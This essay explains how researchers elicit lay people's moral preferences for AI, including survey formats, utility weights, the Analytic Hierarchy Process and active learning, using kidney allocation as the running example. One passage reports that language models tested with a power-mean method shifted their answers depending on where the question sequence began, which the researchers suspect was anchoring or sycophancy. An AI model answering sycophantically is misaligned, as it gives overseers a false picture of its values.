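# Eliciting lay people's moral preferences for AI through scenarios and pairwise trade-offs

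## Asking lay people how an AI should choose

Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to express what they value in a form that others can record and use. Economists use it to price things that no market sells, such as cleaner air or a protected wetland. AI researchers adopted it to learn how people want automated systems to settle moral questions, such as which patient should get an organ or what a chatbot should refuse to do. Their respondents are mostly lay people, who have no training in ethics or AI. Ideally, they are also stakeholders, the people affected by the system's decisions. A typical survey either describes a scenario in which someone must make a decision and asks for a verdict, or shows two options and asks which is better. Researchers then turn the answers into something a machine can follow.

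### Why ask at all

One practical reason to ask lay people is that somebody has to decide what a system puts first, and technical skill does not settle the matter. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with one another, and an algorithm picks the trades using numerical priorities. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, noted that committees often set those priorities ad hoc, through an opaque process. Written ethics guidelines are of limited help. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that guidelines too often state values in language so general that developers must work out what it requires. Two teams that start from the same stated value can therefore build different systems.

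Another reason to ask lay people is legitimacy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that choosing whose values govern a system is not purely a technical matter, and that people should have a say in it, perhaps repeatedly as conditions change. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the values that language models express tend to reflect only a limited part of society. The public also seems to want to be consulted. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reported on a poll in which half of the voters surveyed said that AI is moving too fast.

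In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) studied algorithms that assign students to schools. They argued that satisfying individual preferences over a scarce resource may hold back social justice, and that adding up preferences falls short of democratic control. This objection counts against treating a survey as sufficient, but it is a weaker reason not to run one, since a designer who skips the survey still has to set the priorities somehow.

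### What the answers can set

Designers can use lay people's answers to set what a system prioritises, through numbers, written rules or examples. The numbers are weights for how strongly each consideration counts. For a kidney exchange, Freedman and colleagues estimated weights from lay people's choices between patients. They used the weights only to break ties, where two patients competed for one place in a trade and the algorithm could complete equally many transplants whichever it picked. A high weight for one patient could therefore never reduce the total number of transplants.

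Developers usually guide chatbots with written principles. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible replies to chosen prompts, and the company looked for where their rankings disagreed with the Model Spec. It changed some passages and declined or postponed other changes. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) calls such documents the highest-leverage point in alignment.

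The third route is to train the model on people's decisions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models a little extra training (fine-tuning) on a small set of human decisions about who should get a kidney, and the models' choices moved closer to those of the human population. Nobody has to write down a rule or a weight, which saves work but makes the result harder to inspect and dispute.

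### Two patients, one kidney

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that includes a case where two patients need a transplant and only one kidney is available. This case can be used to compare the ways of asking.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life expected from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
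| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Hours of work expected to be possible afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Body weight | underweight | obese |

Each row is an attribute, a feature on which the options differ, and the possible values of an attribute are its levels. Boerstler and colleagues presented this pair to 82 people, and 52.9% of the answers were for A and 47.1% for B.

A designer could skip the case and use an abstract questionnaire, asking, "How important is fairness in allocating kidneys, from 1 to 7?" This is quick, and over many respondents it shows which values people want a system to take into account. But a rating of 7 doesn't show who the respondent thinks should get the kidney. They may think it fair to choose A, who has waited longer, or to toss a coin. Someone who thinks first of fair shares of life might want to know the patients' ages, which the table omits. The rating also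 doesn't make respondents choose between values, so the same person can give a 7 to saving as many years of life as possible without learning that this can conflict with fairness.

Showing respondents the table and asking "A or B?" makes them face the conflict directly. This is a pairwise comparison, and it is also a forced choice if they cannot answer "equal", "neither" or "cannot decide". A designer then knows which patient a respondent puts first but not why, since a vote for B could rest on the ten extra years of life, the capacity to work, or both. Researchers address this by asking about many pairs and varying the attribute levels systematically, a design known as a choice experiment. From the pattern of answers they can estimate a weight for each attribute, and from two weights a trade-off rate, such as how many years of waiting count for as much as one year of life gained. They cannot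 estimate a weight for an attribute that was never in the table. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) relays the warning that if the options are badly represented, no later processing can produce people's true judgments.

In a graded comparison, respondents also say how much better it is to give the kidney to A. A slider distinguishes someone who barely favours A from someone who finds the case obvious, which a plain choice does not. Participants in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used a related scale to rate criteria for chatbot replies rather than to compare pairs. They scored each criterion from −10 to +10, with the sign meaning "do this" or "avoid this" and the size showing how much they cared. Such scales have no natural unit, so one person's 8 may be another's 5. The midpoint is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the patients seem equal or that the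 respondent is torn between them.

The fourth way is to tell a story. Readers get a page about patients A and B, then choose between them. A is a man who has been on the list for five years and looks after his elderly father. B is a woman who has been on the list for three years and hopes to return to full-time work. This format is closer to how people meet moral problems outside surveys, and it may prompt thoughts that the table would not. It also introduces details that nobody meant to test. The story gives the patients a sex and presents the father as a person, where the table had only a "1" in a cell. If readers now favour A, the designer cannot tell whether the waiting time or the father swayed them.

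### The case for cases

One reason not to ask people directly what they value is that many find it hard to say. Satterfield's *In Search of Value Literacy* (2001), which concerns environmental values, attributes much of this difficulty to the emotionally flat, direct questions that surveys use. Participants who worked with images and narratives expressed a wider range of values, especially moral ones. Satterfield also found that such tasks work best when they are subtle and uncontroversial, which a story about who receives a transplant is unlikely to be.

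The other reason to ask about concrete cases is that values conflict only in particular situations. Almost anyone will agree that a chatbot should be both empathetic and direct. Hitzig and colleagues point out that judging a reply to a difficult message forces people to weigh the two against each other, which a list of principles does not. OpenAI likewise showed its participants prompts and replies instead of asking them to comment on the whole Model Spec. But a concrete case does not guarantee a conflict. OpenAI conceded that its participants judged differences in behaviour in isolation, for example whether a model should write erotica, without considering children's safety. The kidney case always involves a conflict, because giving the organ to one patient means refusing it to the other.

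General questions are still useful for finding which attributes to include in pairwise choices. Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people to name attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and others it ought to ignore. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the researchers had given age as an example, which probably raised its count. Having dependents came up 18 times as something to consider, too few for the researchers to keep it. A separate group of 289 people then chose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health, and their choices determined how much weight each attribute received.

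### Preferences that people build as they answer

All of this assumes that respondents have preferences for a survey to find. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Knowing What You Want* (1988) describes that assumption as an article of faith among students of values, who treat careful questioning as a neutral tool that brings out what is already there. The paper argues that when people do not know what they want, the procedure itself can shape their answers. It can confuse them, hint at a correct reply, or make a vague opinion look firm.

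The evidence came largely from experiments that asked for the same preference in two ways. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a choice between two road safety programmes, of which programme X saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% of respondents chose X. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. If someone gave a cost for X below its actual $55 million, the researchers inferred that this person would reject X at $55 million. By this measure only 4% favoured X, so the two methods would have led a government to fund different programmes.

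Slovic's explanation is that when people choose, they tend to go by the most important attribute, which is easy to do and justify, but when they fill in a number, they have to work out a trade-off. A designer could ask both which patient should get the kidney and how many years of life B would have to gain for the two claims to be equal. If the same effect operates there, a survey that only asks for choices will overstate the weight of whichever attribute people find most important.

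Slovic limits the worry to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, which describes most of the cases that AI researchers ask about. But Boerstler and colleagues included some pairs that were meant to be easy. In one, patient A stood to gain 20 years against B's 5, had two dependents against none and had waited longer, and 99.2% of answers favored A. It is hard to believe that the question created that preference. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) offers a middle position that fits both findings. It holds that people have basic values and, when they have to, build specific preferences from them using whatever cues are at hand. Most respondents surely believe that it is good to live longer and bad to make someone wait, but they may have no rate of exchange between the two, which a weighted system needs, until they are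 asked in a survey.

Computer scientists have known of the problem since at least the early 2000s, when Carenini and Poole discussed its implications for AI research in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) observed in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* that standard methods for learning moral preferences still treat these preferences as stable.

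### Would, should, and on reflection

A respondent can answer consistently without answering the question the researchers meant to ask. Researchers might want to know what a person would do, what she thinks a machine should do, or what rule she would endorse after thinking it over. A respondent might give the kidney to B for the extra years if the decision were hers, but still want hospital software to follow the waiting list and choose A, because she does not trust a program to compare the worth of lives. After an hour's discussion, she might settle on a rule that uses the waiting list except where the difference in years is very large. None of these answers is a mistake, but a designer who wanted one and recorded another would build the wrong system.

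Small differences in wording determine which judgment a survey collects. Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney, which they distinguished from whom the respondent would give it to. Their question does not mention a machine, so anyone who uses the answers to configure software is assuming that people hold humans and machines to the same standard. Interviews by Keswani and colleagues with 20 members of the public about kidney allocation give some reason to doubt that. Thirteen saw a possible use for AI, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

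The rule people endorse on reflection is the hardest to elicit, because they need time to reconsider their answers. In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel ran two forums on energy policy with members of the West German public. They compared participants' intuitive judgments with the results of a formal model built from those participants' stated values. The two conflicted substantially, and the participants were eager to resolve the inconsistencies. People who complete a survey once and never return to it have no chance to do this. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the people whose rankings had prompted them, and it acknowledged that it might have misinterpreted those rankings.

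### Which evidence bears on which doubt

These doubts call for different kinds of study. Whether a handful of choices can yield weights that describe a person is partly a statistical question, which researchers can test by using the weights to predict choices left out of the calculation. They can check whether cases are worth the extra trouble by giving people both ratings and choices and comparing the results. Large forced-choice surveys, such as the Moral Machine with its crash dilemmas for self-driving cars, show which way whole populations lean. A version with a third answer shows how much of that leaning arose because people had only two answers to choose from.

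Researchers need experiments to test whether people construct their preferences in response to the question. If researchers randomly assign people to different wordings of one case, or to a story or a table with the same facts, any reliable difference between the groups is due to how the question was presented. Asking the same person again on another day, as the kidney experiments did, tests whether that person had a settled view. Neither method reveals people's reasons or the options they wanted but weren't offered. To learn about those, researchers have used interviews and, more recently, conversations with language models. Systems built on lay people's answers provide evidence about whether those answers changed what the machine did.

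## How choices and graded comparisons become weights

A kidney allocation survey records choices between patients A and B, but an allocation program needs a numerical weight for each patient attribute. To estimate these weights, researchers assume a rule for how a person's weights lead to their answers, then look for the weights that best explain the answers. The calculation depends on whether respondents only chose a patient or also said how strongly they preferred one.

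### Weights from plain choices

Researchers usually assume that a respondent gives each option an overall score, called its utility, and chooses the option with the higher score. In the simplest version, the score is the sum of each attribute multiplied by its weight. Having a utility function in this sense does not make the respondent a utilitarian. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that someone who thinks a patient's past crimes should count against them also has one.

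Taken literally, the assumption implies that a person always answers the same pair in the same way, which people do not do. Random utility models therefore add a random amount to each score, to stand for whatever the researchers did not measure, such as a lapse of attention or a consideration missing from the table. The respondent still chooses the higher total, but researchers can now say only how likely each choice is. With one convenient assumption about the shape of the randomness, the probability takes the logit form:

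P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

Here U is the utility without its random part, and e is about 2.718. If the two utilities are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's utility is higher by 1, the chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%.

The Bradley-Terry model applies the same formula to options that researchers do not break down into attributes. Each option has a strength, e^U, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Statisticians can rank football teams this way from a list of who beat whom. Similarly, according to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, chatbot developers generally fit a random utility model to people's choices between replies. This gives them a reward function, which scores replies, and they then train the chatbot to raise that score.

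Suppose a respondent's weights are 0.06 per year of life gained and 0.4 per dependent child. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, so A's utility is 20 × 0.06 = 1.2. Patient B would gain 10 years and has two children, so B's utility is (10 × 0.06) + (2 × 0.4) = 1.4. B's utility is 0.2 higher, and the formula gives a 45% chance that the respondent chooses A. The trade-off rate is 0.4 / 0.06, so this respondent values one dependent child as much as about 6.7 years of life gained.

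In a real survey the weights are unknown, and researchers estimate them by maximum likelihood. For each candidate set of weights, they calculate the probability of every answer the respondent gave and multiply these probabilities together. The best estimate is the set with the highest product. Suppose the respondent chose A in the pair above. Weights of 0.06 and 0.4 make that answer 45% likely, while weights of 0.08 and 0.4 give both patients a utility of 1.6 and make it 50% likely. This answer is therefore evidence for a higher weight on years. Other answers will be evidence for a lower one, and the software searches for the weights that best fit all the answers together.

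The ratio of the weights describes what the respondent values, while their overall size describes how reliably the respondent acts on those values. Doubling both weights, to 0.12 and 0.8, leaves the trade-off rate at 6.7 but lowers the chance of choosing A from 45% to 40%. A person with a weight of 0.8 for children therefore doesn't necessarily care twice as much about them as a person with a weight of 0.4. A slight preference looks like a strong one if the respondent always acts on it, because the formula treats consistency as strength of feeling. If a respondent's choices never deviate from a weighted sum, larger weights always fit better, so there is no best estimate unless the analyst adds a penalty for large weights.

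A weighted sum gives each attribute the same weight whatever the others are. A respondent might care more about dependents when the patient is young, which the sum cannot express unless researchers add a term for the combination. Keswani and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued in 1988 that the moral status of an act is not always a total of separately weighted features. Some polls on public spending suggest that the problem also arises in practice. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), participants chose between pairs of budgets, and researchers checked the choices against five models of utility. For every model, there was at least one comparison on which fewer than a quarter of participants were at least 90% consistent with it. Even when each spending issue had its own weight, fewer than 20% of participants were fully consistent. Choices about patients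 may be more consistent than choices about budgets, but that can't be assumed.

### Asking how much more

Researchers can also ask respondents how strong a preference is instead of inferring it. The best-known procedure is the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty published in 1977 and Wang and Rangaiah (2025) describe step by step in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*. Respondents compare two criteria at a time and rate how much more important one is, using 1 for equal, 3 for moderately more, 5 for strongly, 7 for very strongly and 9 for extremely, with even numbers for ratings in between. These first comparisons don't describe any patients, so this stage resembles an abstract questionnaire, except that respondents cannot give every value the highest rating. In the full procedure, they then compare the options under each criterion in the same way.

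A respondent might say that years of life gained are moderately more important than dependents (3) and strongly more important than waiting time (5), and that dependents are slightly more important than waiting time (2).

| | Years gained | Dependents | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Dependents | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Waiting time | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

The respondent supplies only the three numbers above the diagonal, because each number below it is the reciprocal of one above. For example, if years count three times as much as dependents, then dependents count a third as much as years. This makes the table a reciprocal matrix. With n criteria, the respondent makes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, which is 3 for three criteria and 21 for seven.

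No set of weights fits all three judgments exactly, because 3 times 2 is 6 but the respondent said 5. Saaty uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix. With three criteria, taking the cube root of the product of each row and dividing it by the sum of the three roots gives the same weights. The roots are 2.47, 0.87 and 0.46, so the weights are about 0.65 for years gained, 0.23 for dependents and 0.12 for waiting time.

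The matrix also shows how consistent the answers are. Multiplying the eigenvector by the matrix scales it by a factor called the principal eigenvalue. This factor equals the number of criteria, n, if the judgments agree perfectly, and is larger otherwise. Here it is 3.004. Subtracting 3 and dividing by n − 1, which is 2, gives a consistency index of about 0.002. Saaty divided this index by its average for matrices of random judgments, which is 0.58 for three criteria, to get the consistency ratio. Here the ratio is about 0.003, below the usual limit of 0.10.

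If the middle judgment changes from 5 to 1/2, waiting time becomes slightly more important than years gained. The answers then form a circle, with years above dependents, dependents above waiting time, and waiting time above years. The consistency ratio rises to about 0.63. The calculation still returns weights of 0.38 for years, 0.29 for dependents and 0.33 for waiting time, and the inconsistency isn't visible from the weights alone. They also rank waiting time above dependents, which contradicts the respondent's answer. A designer who skipped the consistency check would be configuring a system with weights derived from contradictory judgments.

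Plain choices would also reveal the circle, but not the small mismatch between 5 and 6, and they would show only the order of the three values. A respondent who ranks them in that order could hold weights of 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12 or of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The extra information in graded comparisons makes the AHP attractive to people who build machines. Wohlrab and Garlan (2021), in *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems*, proposed it for setting a robot's priorities. In their example, a stakeholder very strongly prefers safety to speed (7), extremely prefers safety to saving energy (9), and rates speed and saving energy equally. The resulting weights are 0.8 for safety and 0.1 for each of the others. They had yet to run a case study with real stakeholders.

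### What "strongly" means

The weights depend on how words are converted into numbers, and much of the criticism starts with this step. Treating "strongly" as 5 assumes that everyone uses it to mean five times as important. Researchers have proposed other conversions, including squaring Saaty's numbers or taking their square roots. For the respondent above, the same answers give years gained a weight of 0.65 with Saaty's numbers, 0.49 with their square roots, and 0.86 with their squares.

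Saaty's scale is also uneven. When a respondent compares just two criteria, moving from 1 to 2 raises the larger weight from 50% to 67%, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it from 89% to 90%. Because the scale stops at 9, some sensible answers cannot be consistent. Someone who rates one criterion strongly more important than a second (a score of 5), and the second strongly more important than a third, would need a 25 to compare the first with the third. If they choose 9, the highest score available, their consistency ratio is 0.101 and they fail the test.

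*The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 1999) traced the scale to psychophysics, the study of how people perceive the size of a stimulus. In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) answered critics who wanted to change the scale. They called the rival scales passing suggestions that lacked proof or validating examples, and said the original had done well on many problems with known answers.

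But Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo (1997), in *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements*, had already found evidence for the critics' view. They asked people to show what the verbal grades meant by adjusting the heights of bars on a screen, and to describe in words how the areas of different shapes compared. The meaning of a phrase varied between people and with the set of items being compared. Some other scales gave more accurate estimates and more consistent answers than the 1 to 9 scale. Accuracy can be checked for areas because they have a true ratio, but there is no true ratio for the importance of dependents relative to waiting time, so success with known quantities is little evidence that a 5 is right for a moral judgment. *Impacts of fundamental scale on the final scores in pairwise comparisons* adds that differences in how people read the words matter most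 when someone combines a group's answers.

Respondents may also struggle to meet the consistency limit. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026), ten pairs of law students applied the AHP to legal questions after training guided by a specialist. The researchers discarded 12 of the 20 sets of judgments because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent. Lay people answering an online survey would get far less help. The standard advice is to ask respondents to review their answers, which may prompt reflection but may also teach them which numbers the software accepts. Saaty and colleagues prefer tolerating a little inconsistency to correcting people's judgments without asking them, which seems right when those judgments concern their values.

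### When a third patient changes the order

A more damaging objection concerns rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of those already there. The original AHP scores each option by its share of the total under each criterion, so every score depends on the other options. Suppose patients A and B from the kidney survey are compared only on years gained and years waiting, with equal weight on each. A has 10 of the 30 years to be gained and 5 of the 8 years of waiting, which averages to a score of 0.48. B scores 0.52 and gets the kidney. Adding a third patient changes these shares and can move A ahead of B.

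| Patient | Years gained | Years waiting | Score with A and B only | Score after C joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| B | 20 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| C | 30 | 1 | – | 0.31 |

C comes last, yet C's arrival moves the kidney from B to A. Nobody's view of A, B or the criteria has changed.

Saaty and colleagues reply that reversals are sometimes reasonable. They borrow the story of a woman who slightly prefers one of two hats, but buys the other when the shop assistant finds a second copy of the one she prefers, because she does not want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Her switch is reasonable, but it is hard to see a counterpart in the kidney case, where B's claim against A does not depend on how many other people are ill.

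Their other, technical reply is to use the AHP's "ideal mode", which scores each option relative to the best option in the first set, so options added later cannot change existing scores. With 20 years gained and 5 years waiting as the two standards, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.80 both before and after C joins, so their order stays the same. But C, who ranked last under the other convention, scores 0.85 and gets the kidney. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* points out that rankings based on weighted averages, including the AHP's, depend on how the analyst scales the scores, even when the weights stay fixed.

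Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, called the resulting rankings arbitrary. He blamed the assumption that people can weigh criteria without knowing the options, and recommended combining the AHP with multiattribute utility theory, in which a weight belongs to a stated range of an attribute. A respondent would then compare ten extra years of life with four extra years of waiting, instead of "benefit" with "waiting". Saaty and colleagues object that such weights are scaling constants rather than measures of importance. That is hardly a drawback for an allocation program, which needs a rate of exchange between years of life and years of waiting. The logit weights in the first example already have this form, and the utility they give a patient does not depend on who else is waiting.

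### How many pairs, and in what order

The order of the questions can also affect the answers. *Stability of Ranking-Dependent Pair-Wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk, 2026) reports from earlier work that experts judged more accurately and consistently when they first compared the items farthest apart in a rough ranking, then moved on to closer ones. The respondent above would therefore start by comparing years gained with waiting time. This order is easy to adopt, but it requires a ranking first.

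Asking fewer questions also helps, because people tire. Comparing every pair among seven items takes 21 comparisons. Six are enough to connect all the items, but they leave no way to check the answers for consistency. Tsyganok and colleagues tested patterns of 11 comparisons by adding errors of up to 30% to simulated judgments. In their examples, comparing every item with the best and the second-best gave more stable weights than their own pattern, which compares the items farthest apart first. This held whether errors were unrelated or moderately related to the distance between items. Because the experts were simulated, the result shows more about how errors affect the weights than about how real respondents answer.

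### Sliders and rated pairs

A slider avoids words such as "strongly" and can be used with whole cases instead of bare criteria. Suppose it runs from −10 (B is much better) to +10 (A is much better), and the respondent with weights of 0.06 per year and 0.4 per child moves it ten points for each unit of difference in utility. When A would gain ten more years than B but B has two more children, the respondent marks −2. When B has only one more child, the respondent marks +2. The second child moves the slider by 4 points, so ten years must be worth 6 points, and one child is worth about 6.7 years. Plain choices of B in the first pair and A in the second would show only that a child is worth between 5 and 10 years.

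This precision depends on every point on the slider being the same size. If the respondent had marked +4 in the second pair, the rate would have been 6.0. Analysts can instead use only the order of the marks, so that a 4 counts as more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much, though this loses some precision. When marks are averaged across respondents, people who habitually push sliders to the end will dominate the result. Researchers can rescale each person's marks to a common range, but this also erases any real difference in how much people care.

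Much of the case for richer answers is mathematical. If each person answers one question and the group splits evenly between A and B, the split could mean that half the group cares only about years and half only about dependents, or that everyone is torn. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that, even in simple settings, one plain comparison per person cannot show which option is better by an egalitarian standard that favours broad appeal over a high average. Two comparisons per person, or asking each person for the best of three options, can be enough under mild conditions. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) shows that one comparison per person is enough, however, to estimate a group's average preferences.

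A designer may therefore get much of the benefit of graded answers by asking each person a second plain question, whose answer doesn't depend on how they interpret "strongly". Response times can also carry information about how strong a preference is, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Recording them takes no extra effort from the respondent, although a slow answer may just come from a slow reader.

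### Letting earlier answers pick the next question

When a survey can ask only a few questions, it makes sense to choose each one based on the earlier answers, an approach computer scientists call active learning. Someone who picks B in the first worked pair, preferring two more children to ten more years, implies that a child is worth more than 5 years. The next question could usefully set one child against 8 years. If the respondent now picks the years, the rate lies between 5 and 8, and the one after that can set one child against 6.5 years. Asking about one child against 20 years would be a waste, because the earlier answers already imply that the respondent would pick the years.

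Real surveys have more than two attributes, so the range becomes a region in a space with one dimension for each weight. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a recent version for choices between lotteries. It uses prior information to set the starting region and assumes that the respondent's true utility function lies inside it. Keswani and colleagues tested two other common methods. One picks the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks many plausible sets of weights and picks the pair whose answer should narrow them most.

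They compared both with random questions, using simulated respondents who answered up to 50 comparisons. They scored each method by the share of 1,000 further choices that its estimated weights predicted correctly. Active learning was more accurate as long as a respondent's weights stayed the same. The researchers then made the simulated respondents behave more like people facing an unfamiliar moral problem.

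Some respondents changed their minds partway through, for instance by dropping every attribute except the one they had found most important. With five attributes and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning again within about ten more. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes worse. The small example shows why. If a respondent comes to think that a child is worth 12 years, a program that has settled on a range of 5 to 8 will keep asking about that range, while a random question might happen to reveal the change.

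Other simulated respondents, instead of using a weighted sum, followed if-then rules, let one attribute change the importance of another, or considered facts that were not in the table. The further they departed from the assumed model, the smaller the advantage of active learning, until it disappeared. When respondents had fixed weights but made random errors on close comparisons, the Bayesian method still beat random questions, in one test after only 20 comparisons. When the weights themselves varied randomly from question to question, neither active method helped in most cases.

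No human took part, so these results don't measure how much accuracy a real survey would lose, but they do show that early answers need care. People who have never thought about kidney allocation are likely to change their preferences during the first questions, and those answers influence which questions come later. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some early answers or giving recent ones more weight, and letting the model include combinations of attributes. Mixing in random questions would also help, because the answers could reveal that the program's estimate is out of date.

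### From weights to a welfare function

Weights for attributes do not settle how to balance one person's loss against another's. A welfare function does this, by turning the effects on everybody into one number. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, proposed to find a decision-maker's function through comparisons. They measure harm rather than benefit and use a family of formulas known as power means. For two groups that count equally, with harms s and t, the total is

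((s^p + t^p) / 2)^(1/p)

and everything depends on p. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, as a utilitarian would want. As p grows, the larger harm counts for more, and at infinity only the worst-off group matters.

Suppose one relief plan leaves both groups with a harm of 5, and another leaves them with harms of 1 and 8. At p = 1 the second plan is better, because its average is 4.5. At p = 2 its score is 5.7, so the equal plan is better. The two tie at a p of about 1.35, so a single choice shows whether the decision-maker's p is above or below that value. The next pair can then split the remaining range, much as in the search for the worth of a child. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, had already proved that power means can be learned from a reasonable number of comparisons, even noisy ones. The newer procedure uses earlier answers to choose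 each comparison, and it needed about ten on average to reach a very small margin of error.

The method can recover a whole welfare function only because it fixes the formula and the weight of each group in advance, leaving p as the only unknown. Becquey and colleagues also tested it on four language models rather than on people, and the outcome depended on where the search began. In a disaster-relief scenario, the models came out roughly utilitarian when the search started at p = 1 and more egalitarian when it started at infinity. The researchers suspect that the opening questions anchored the models, or that the models' answers were sycophantic. They suggest adding some random dilemmas to the sequence, which could also show whether human respondents anchor in the same way.

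## Importance ratings compared with choices between cases

Estimating weights from comparisons takes many questions, so a designer might prefer to have people rate each value on a scale instead. Psychologists have used such abstract questionnaires for decades, and some are better tested than any survey of kidney allocation. But ratings don't require people to choose between values. Whether they can still supply the trade-off rates a system needs is partly a logical question and partly an empirical one.

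### Two standard questionnaires

The Schwartz Value Survey lists several dozen values, each with a short explanation, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)". Respondents rate each value as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Researchers combine the ratings into scores for broader values, including benevolence, which concerns people close to the respondent, and universalism, which concerns everyone.

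The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is based on a theory that moral judgment rests on five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Future of nature, our future* describes the questionnaire as two halves with 30 items in total, all on six-point scales. In one half, people rate how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone acted unfairly" are when they judge right and wrong. In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements such as "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself". That item sets two values against each other, but not in a particular situation. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* points out that the developers meant this half to capture judgments in context, yet the statements are general.

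MFQ scores are fairly steady over time. Each score averages several items, so one careless answer changes it little. When the developers gave the questionnaire to students twice, about five weeks apart, the two scores for each foundation correlated at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. These correlations show that people kept roughly the same position relative to one another. That is useful for comparing people, but it does not show what any of them would decide.

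General moral values have been poor predictors of specific behaviour. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) reviews earlier studies that used such values to explain particular kinds of behaviour. Significant correlations did not exceed 0.2 to 0.3, so values accounted for at most 4 to 9% of the variation in what people did. Research on Schwartz's values has generally found weak to moderate effects, and these may be too high, because many studies ask people to describe their behaviour in terms almost as general as the values themselves. In three new studies, van den Berg and colleagues compared scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and a similar questionnaire with what people said they had done, such as volunteering or following COVID-19 rules. The scores again predicted little, though values worded for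 the specific context did somewhat better.

They attribute the weak link between values and acts to the steps that come between them. A person must notice that a value is at stake, feel responsible, and weigh it against other values, and the weight each value gets depends on the situation. A civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty may refuse to bend the rules on a permit for a friend, but would probably save that friend first if the friend and a stranger were both drowning.

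None of this shows that choices between cases would do better. Someone who picks patient A in a survey might act differently in a hospital, and volunteering depends on free time as well as values. A designer usually wants to predict a judgment, such as who should get the kidney, rather than an act. The small improvement from context-specific wording is therefore the more relevant result, because it suggests that detail about the situation is useful.

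### Important over what range?

Decision analysts object that even people who knew their own values perfectly couldn't give a definite answer to "How important is cost?" until they knew how much the costs differed. Rent matters a great deal to someone choosing between flats at $1,000 and $3,000 a month, but hardly at all if the more expensive flat costs $1,010.

The same is true of patients. For the respondent whose weights were 0.06 per year of life gained and 0.4 per dependent child, the table shows how much each attribute can matter in two groups of patients, assuming these are the only two attributes.

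| | Wide range of years | Narrow range of years |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained, worst to best | 5 to 25 | 10 to 12 |
| Difference this makes to utility | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Dependent children, worst to best | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Difference this makes to utility | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct importance of years | 60% | 13% |
| Correct importance of children | 40% | 87% |

In both columns, this respondent values one child at about 6.7 years of life. But the question "Which matters more, years or children?" has opposite answers in the two columns. If the respondent gives the 60:40 answer for the narrow group too, a designer who applies it will divide 60 points between two years of life and 40 points between two children. One child will then appear to be worth eight months of life.

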